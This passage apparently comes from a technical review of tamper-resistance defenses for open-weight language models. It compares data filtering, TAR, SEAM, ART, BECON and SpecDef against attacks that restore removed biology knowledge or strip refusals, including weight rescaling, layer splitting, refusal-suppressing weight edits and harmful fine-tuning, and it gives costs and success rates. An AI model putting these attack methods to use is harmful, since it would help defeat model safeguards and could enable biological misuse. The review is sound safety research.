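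O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, noting that WMDP cost over $200,000 to make. But that sum also paid for experts to write the test questions, and its biomedical papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. The argument is stronger for truly dangerous material, which may not be collected anywhere.

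Stephen Casper, one of the lead authors, claimed more than the paper supports when he said in the University of Oxford's announcement that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

### A second-party test of the released models

O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models, including the unfiltered one, so other researchers could test the claim. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues attacked the strongly filtered and the unfiltered models after a simple change to their weights.

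Language models of this kind compute how much attention each word gives another by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. If someone multiplies all the query weights by 8 and divides all the key weights by 8, the products and the model's output stay the same, but the model now learns at a different speed. Suppose a model's output is just q × k. One step of gradient descent changes the output roughly in proportion to q² + k². This sum is 2 when both are 1, but about 64 when q is 8 and k is 1/8, so the second model learns about 32 times as fast at first. In a full network, rescaling can also slow learning down.

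Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 293 steps on 1,173 of the WMDP biology questions and tested it on the other 100. These are averages over three runs:

| Model | Query weights multiplied by | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Strong filter | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

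They conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering once rescaling is taken into account. The table supports a weaker conclusion. The second row shows that an unfiltered model can be made slow to learn. An attacker would never do that, and could reverse it if a developer had, so the useful comparison is between the fastest-learning version of each model. On new questions, the filtered model's disadvantage shrank from 14.7 points to 6.0, which could be due to chance with only 100 questions. But Rosati and colleagues did not report testing the unfiltered model with its query weights multiplied by 8, which might have made it learn faster too.

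The filtered model probably didn't learn much biology from about a thousand exam questions, even though its 54.0% is higher than the 52.8% that the unfiltered model scored on the full set of questions before any attack. The test used the original WMDP questions, including those that a model can answer from the choices alone, so fine-tuning may have taught it to spot patterns in the choices. Repeating the attack with the stricter questions would help to settle this.

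Even so, the experiment shows a gap in the original evaluation. With plain gradient descent, rescaling the weights acts much like changing the learning rate for part of the network, and O'Brien and colleagues reported only one learning rate. Nobody appears to have repeated their full 305-million-token attack with the variety of settings that Qi and colleagues used against TAR. *Bergson (2026)* fine-tuned the strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, but the aim was to find which parts of the text taught it the most.

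Rosati and colleagues also proved that the absence of knowledge cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. Their example is a model with one weight, a. The correct output is X, which is either 1 or −1, and the model outputs aX. When a = 0, the output is always 0, so it contains no information about X. The loss is ½(a − 1)², so a single gradient step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, and the model is then always right. Real models are far more complicated, but any proof that a model resists relearning would have to cover how it learns as well as what it knows.

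### Related experiments from 2026

No one seems to have published a replication on a language model with more than 6.9 billion weights. Several teams have studied filtering in smaller models, which take little enough compute to train at a range of sizes.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion weights while trying to preserve related knowledge of biology. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a mostly harmless article could stay in the training data with its medical passages blanked out. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering damaged knowledge of biology less than document filtering did. Token filtering also became more effective as models grew. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained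 with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

Those factors describe the model before an attack, and reversing the effect of filtering takes far less computation than they might suggest. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used the same medical test and counted how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered one. With document filtering, a model with about a billion weights needed only 100,000 tokens, and the number did not rise with model size. Token filtering raised the number to 230,000.

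These numbers are thousands of times smaller than the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' attack. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a model may learn to predict the typical wording of medical papers long before it can answer exam questions about them. But they show that the 10,000-step figure is specific to one model, one subject and one kind of test, and that filtering doesn't provide a fixed amount of protection.

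Glarou and Jaggi then supplemented filtering by taking one step after every 50 ordinary training steps to make the model worse at predicting the most clearly medical of the removed documents. With this addition, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens against the largest model, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. That was only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining, and every model they attacked eventually caught up with the unfiltered one.

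In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Developers have used filtering to remove viral sequences from the training data of several open-weight biology models. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data that excluded all viral proteins. This made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral sequences but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins.

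Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance at every model size. Larger models took more computation, but even the most expensive case took only 12 to 20 hours on one high-end GPU and cost $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' safeguard would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data. They interpret the original result as evidence that about 10,000 steps are enough to recover the lost knowledge, not that the model was still safe at that point.

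### Where the cost falls

The image defenses that survived were all less accurate on ordinary inputs, and a defense that seemed to have no drawback was usually broken. Filtering appears to be an exception. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter by 0.1. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training, even when both stages covered all the text.

General performance may have dropped so little because a filtered language model only has to lack knowledge of one subject, which most general tests hardly touch. A robust image classifier, by contrast, has to resist small changes to every image it sees, which affects everything it learns. The loss from filtering should appear in neighbouring fields, where the original tests were not well suited to detect it. O'Brien and colleagues examined MMLU's school and college biology questions separately, but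 left virology and medical genetics out of both of their special subsets because those topics overlapped with the removed material.

Glarou and Jaggi did find that filtering harmed knowledge closely related to the filtered subject. In their models, document filtering hardly affected general knowledge, but it raised the loss on biology questions by a quarter to a third as much as on medical ones. Adding the suppression steps made the damage to biology knowledge worse.

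Filtering may also deprive a model of other knowledge. A random sample of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed included a review of the causes of Crohn's disease, an encyclopedia article on combining antibiotics, a news story about oil prices during the pandemic and an article on a college basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19. Better filters could keep the oil and basketball articles, but the medical documents are harder to keep because knowledge that helps to treat infections overlaps with knowledge that could help to cause them.

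The other large drawback is that filtering must happen before pretraining. A developer who is about to train a model can add it at little extra expense, but one who has already trained a model, or who later finds a gap in the filter, must retrain from scratch. Training one of the 6.9-billion-weight models took about 15,600 GPU-hours, and a $476,000 computing contract covered all the pretraining runs. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning attack takes about ten GPU-hours.

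People with good reasons to want the missing knowledge can restore it as an attacker would, by fine-tuning the model or putting the relevant papers in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues see this as an advantage for models that stay on a company's own servers, because the company could give only trusted users access to a database of the removed material. The developer of an open-weight model can't restrict access this way.

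## Other tamper-resistance methods under common tests and with proofs

The TAR and Deep Ignorance papers each use their own attacks, test questions and definition of success, so their results are hard to compare with each other or with results for the dozens of other tamper-resistance methods. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) runs the same attacks on many models, much as AutoAttack does for image classifiers.

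### Nine attacks on 21 models

Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model. Two use harmless data, to imitate a developer who accidentally weakens the safeguards, and six use harmful examples. The ninth attack alters the model's internal values while it runs.

Hossain and colleagues used an automatic search to try 40 settings for each attack and model. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10% of its starting value. Without this limit, the search can select models that no longer refuse but are of little use. For example, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under one attack scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

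A language model then graded the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the attacked model refused and how specific and convincing its answers were. The worst-case score was above 0.74 for all 21 models, which had up to eight billion weights. The undefended models with seven or eight billion weights had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. The strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models was fine-tuning on harmful requests combined with a known trick for getting past refusals.

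Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defenses. TAR did best, lowering the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But its MMLU-Pro score was about 0.18 before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but a more lenient grader raised the score only to 0.24. The harmfulness score also depends on answer quality, so part of TAR's lower harmfulness score may come from the damage it does to the model.

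Larger models were no safer. In a smaller test with 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

### Seven defenses and a weaker attack

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to three models, using the original papers' settings. Four (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the average harmfulness score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's on two of the three models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others. The remaining two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from about 0.4 to below 0.1, yet the average harmfulness score stayed at 0.70 or more.

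Several of these defenses were meant for weaker attackers, so the team also ran a weakened attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. They tuned two defenses against the strongest version of this attack that they could find, then searched for new attack settings against the tuned models. Booster, which trains a model so that a simulated step of harmful fine-tuning has little effect, lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base model. Against full-strength fine-tuning, every version of both defenses scored at least 0.82.

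The 0.07 could still matter to a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers, because the company can limit the number of steps and filter the data. Nobody can enforce those limits on a person who has downloaded the weights. Nobody can enforce a limit on how much an attacker alters an image either, but larger alterations are more noticeable. Raising the share of harmful data from 2% to 100% has no such drawback.

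Designers have also overstated how long their defenses last. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. According to the review, papers on these defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best result in tests by second parties is several hundred. Stephen Casper is also an author of TamperBench and of Deep Ignorance, which reported resistance to 10,000 steps.

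### Self-destructing models

Some researchers accept that an attacker can fine-tune the model, so they try to make the fine-tuned model useless. Henderson and colleagues introduced the idea of self-destructing models in 2023. In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) developed a version called SEAM, in which harmful fine-tuning is supposed to destroy the model's general abilities.

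Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. SEAM adds the cosine of the angle between them to its training loss:

cos(g_a, g_b) = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖)

SEAM trains the model so that the gradients of the harmful loss, g_a, and the harmless loss, g_b, point in opposite directions. An attacker who takes a small step of size η to lower the harmful loss then changes the harmless loss by about −η(g_a · g_b), which is an increase because the gradients are opposed. With gradients of length 1, a cosine of −0.8 and a step of 0.01, the harmless loss rises by about 0.008. SEAM also raises the loss on harmful answers, so that the attacker needs more of these steps, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests.

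SEAM lowered Llama-2-7B's average score on four general tests only from 51.6% to 50.8%. After harmful fine-tuning at a high learning rate, the average fell below 30%, close to random guessing on some tests. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score is above 10% and its general score is still above 30%. No attack in their main comparison met both conditions.

In another experiment, however, one attack did when the attacker used harmful topics that SEAM's training had not covered. This attack, the gentlest, produced a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%. SEAM still helped, since the undefended model's harmfulness score was 27.1%.

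Destroying the model is also a weak deterrent, because the attacker can reload the original file and try again with gentler settings. Wang and colleagues tested some attacks meant to preserve the model's abilities, for example by mixing harmful data with harmless data, and SEAM resisted them. They leave testing attacks designed more specifically to avoid destroying the model to future work.

SEAM's theorem concerns only the defender's training and sets no limit on what an attacker can achieve. The exact gradient of the cosine term would take too much computation, so SEAM estimates it from small changes to the weights. The theorem limits the error in that estimate, assuming that the loss's second derivatives change smoothly, and it can apply to large language models.

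### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

SEAM's trap works only if the attacker follows the gradient of the harmful loss. Kuo and colleagues tested two well-known attacks that don't. One edits the weights directly to suppress refusals, and the other fills in the start of the model's reply with words of agreement.

The edit was much more effective. On three sets of harmful requests, a SEAM-protected Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered at most 2% of requests before the edit and between 73% and 96% after it. These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked, so they overstate what a single edit can do. However, ten versions chosen in advance achieved on average 85% of the success rate of all 96 against SEAM and TAR.

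The results for TAR are inconsistent. On one set of requests, the success rate was 26% in one experiment and 83% in another. On a different set, two tables in the paper give 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same test.

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which does for this edit what TAR does for fine-tuning. At each training step, ART simulates the edit on every layer, picks the layer where it does the most harm, and updates the original weights to make the edited model worse at giving harmful answers. These are the shares of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered after each attack:

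| Defense | After fine-tuning | After the weight edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART helped against the edit used in its training but not against fine-tuning. Adding it to TAR gave the best overall result, but the model still answered 67% of harmful requests after the edit. ART alone also made a smaller model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

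The table also shows how SEAM, developed by Wang and colleagues, performed when Kuo and colleagues tested it. It barely reduced harmfulness after fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues trained their own version, using different data than Wang and colleagues did, so a better-trained version might do better.

### Curvature and the condition number

Several teams have looked for a mathematical reason why fine-tuning should be slow. They start from the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The Hessian's condition number κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest.

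Suppose the loss is ½(100a² + b²), so that κ is 100. Gradient descent diverges along a if the learning rate is above 0.02. At a rate of 0.01, a single step brings a to zero, but b shrinks by only 1% per step and takes 459 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. If both curvatures were 1, one step at a learning rate of 1 would bring both a and b to zero.

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, train a model so that κ is large for a harmful task and small for other tasks. Their argument relies on a standard bound for gradient descent:

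‖wₜ − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖²

Here wₜ denotes the attacker's weights after t steps and w* the best possible weights. If κ is large, the bound shrinks slowly. But it is an upper bound on the remaining distance, so it guarantees the attacker a minimum speed and does not limit how fast the attacker can go. In the example above, an attacker who starts at a = 1 and b = 0 finishes in one step, although κ is 100.

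Zheng and colleagues prove that their training method raises κ for the harmful task if the steps are small enough and the smallest curvature is unique. The proof covers linear models with a squared loss and an attacker who trains only the last layer. They also show that the method cannot work if the harmful and harmless data vary along the same directions in the same order. Their experiments include two kinds of deep image network, but the theory covers neither these nor language models. An attacker who trains more layers falls outside the threat model. Even in the linear case, an attacker can compute the best last layer directly with a standard formula instead of using gradient descent.

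Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, make the same objection to the upper bound and prove a lower bound on the attacker's remaining loss. This lower bound depends on κ and on the size of the gradients along the attacker's path. Fine-tuning is provably slow only if κ is large and those gradients stay small, so they use their method, BECON, to try to move the model to a region where the harmful loss is nearly flat.

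The theorem assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, everywhere, and that the attacker uses plain gradient descent on the whole dataset at once. A language model's loss doesn't have this shape, and attackers normally use small batches and other optimizers. BECON also flattens the loss only around the released weights, while the bound requires small gradients along the whole training path.

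The experiments did use language models, and they show how the plateau fails. These are the shares of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B after different numbers of epochs of harmful fine-tuning:

| Defense | 5 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 54.9% |
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 55.8% |
| BECON | 1.0% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 52.5% |

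Raising the learning rate tenfold, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, similarly increased harmful answers under BECON from 1.0% to 47.9%. An attacker can safely take larger steps on a flat surface. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

In a separate test with a mixture of harmful and harmless data, raising the condition number alone lowered harmful answers from 23.9% to 20.1%. The plateau alone lowered them to 10.4%, and the two together lowered them to 3.7%. So the condition number mattered less than the plateau, even in the designers' own tests.

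### Steeper weights and how to undo them

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, make the loss extremely steep, the opposite of a plateau. Their method, SpecDef, picks a few weight matrices and multiplies by a large number their largest singular values, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs. It then inserts layers that cancel the change, so the model's outputs stay almost the same.

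A proof shows that the Hessian's largest curvature is at least proportional to a matrix's largest singular value, with a factor that depends on how well neighbouring parts of the network line up with that matrix. The proof covers several standard designs, including the transformers used in language models. When the curvature in one direction is very high, the attacker has to choose between a learning rate at which training diverges and one so low that the other weights hardly change.

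The inference from curvature to slow training is weaker, for the reason Nguyen and colleagues gave. The standard results the paper cites give a sufficient number of training steps, but a particular attack may need far fewer. In the paper's own experiments, for example, harmful fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B with a multiplier of 1,000 and a low learning rate took an average of 33 steps instead of 293. It reached an average harmfulness score of 67%, although at least one of the three runs diverged.

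Larger multipliers worked better. At 10,000, training diverged in every attempt to restore biological knowledge to a model that had unlearned it, at all five learning rates tested. The same multiplier also stopped fine-tuning of a model with 20 billion weights. However, SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons to release open weights.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also attacked ten earlier defenses at several learning rates. The table gives the average number of steps needed to score above 60% on the WMDP biology questions, with the final score in brackets where the attack fell short:

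| Model | Score before attack | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | over 510 (46.8%) | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0% | over 510 (30.7%) | 66 | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance, strong filter | 40.8% | – | over 510 (47.6%) | 126 |

TAR would have appeared to work if tested only at the lowest learning rate. Deep Ignorance lasted longest of the ten at the highest rate, but its 126 steps were far fewer than the 10,000 reported in another test. The two figures are not directly comparable because this test used the original WMDP questions, on which scores partly reflect exam technique.

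SpecDef doesn't withstand a determined attacker either, as its designers prove. An attacker can split each steep layer into k layers, which reduces a singular value of M to the k-th root of M. With k = 2, a multiplier of one million becomes 1,000, and with k = 3 it becomes 100. In one test with a multiplier of one billion on a single layer, adding three layers let the attacker succeed in 30 steps. When every layer of a small model was protected, the attacker had to make the model four to ten times larger, depending on the multiplier, but even at ten times the size, each training step took only about three times as long.

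The paper concludes that controlling the speed of training cannot provide security against informed attackers. Its proof covers methods that slow training by increasing the model's largest curvature while keeping its outputs the same. The proof assumes bounded inputs and well-behaved activation functions, which is reasonable for language models. The broad conclusion is plausible but not proved, because the paper relies on earlier work to rule out other ways of slowing training, such as trapping the attacker at a poor local minimum.

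### What a certificate would have to cover

No method described here has a proof that a large language model resists tampering. Rosati and colleagues, who tested the Deep Ignorance models after rescaling their weights, define such a proof, a tamper-resistance certificate, as a lower bound on the number of training steps that any attack in a stated family needs. If attackers can rescale the weights without changing the model's outputs, the bound also has to hold for the version that learns fastest. In one of their experiments, rescaling a small model that had undergone unlearning cut the number of steps needed to recover the lost ability from 280 to 25.

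An image certificate covers every image within the budget, however the attacker searches. The curvature theorems cover only gradient descent from the released weights, so they don't apply if the attacker changes the optimizer, restructures the network or edits the weights directly.

### Scoring the methods

The table compares these methods with PGD adversarial training on the main features of the surviving image defenses. In the table, a claim is precise if it states a result, a limit on the attack and what the attacker knows. The table leaves out whether the designers' attacks could find a planted weakness, because most papers show only that their attacks worked on undefended models or weaker defenses, which is an easier test.

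| Method | Proof, or training against near-worst attacks | Benefit under strong attacks | Precise claim | Main cost | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training (images) | Yes, near-worst attacks | Yes | Yes | 7.9 points of clean accuracy | Held |
| TAR | No | Small | Partly | MMLU-Pro falls from 0.45 to 0.18 | Original claim failed |
| Deep Ignorance | No | Some delay | Partly | Knowledge of related biology | Weaker than reported |
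| Booster | No | No | Partly | MMLU-Pro falls by 0.08 to 0.14 on one model | Worked only against weak attacks |
| SEAM | No | Very small | Partly | Small in its designers' tests | Failed, in a retrained version |
| ART | Only for one kind of edit | Partial, for that edit | No | More refusals of harmless requests in one model | None known |
| Condition-number immunization | Only that κ rises in linear models | Not tested on language models | Yes, for linear models | Unknown for language models | None known |
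| BECON | Only for losses unlike a language model's | Very small | Partly | Up to 4.6 points on general tests | None known |
| SpecDef | Proves high curvature, not resistance | No, once the attacker adds layers | Yes, and excludes informed attackers | Blocks harmless fine-tuning | None known; its designers broke it |
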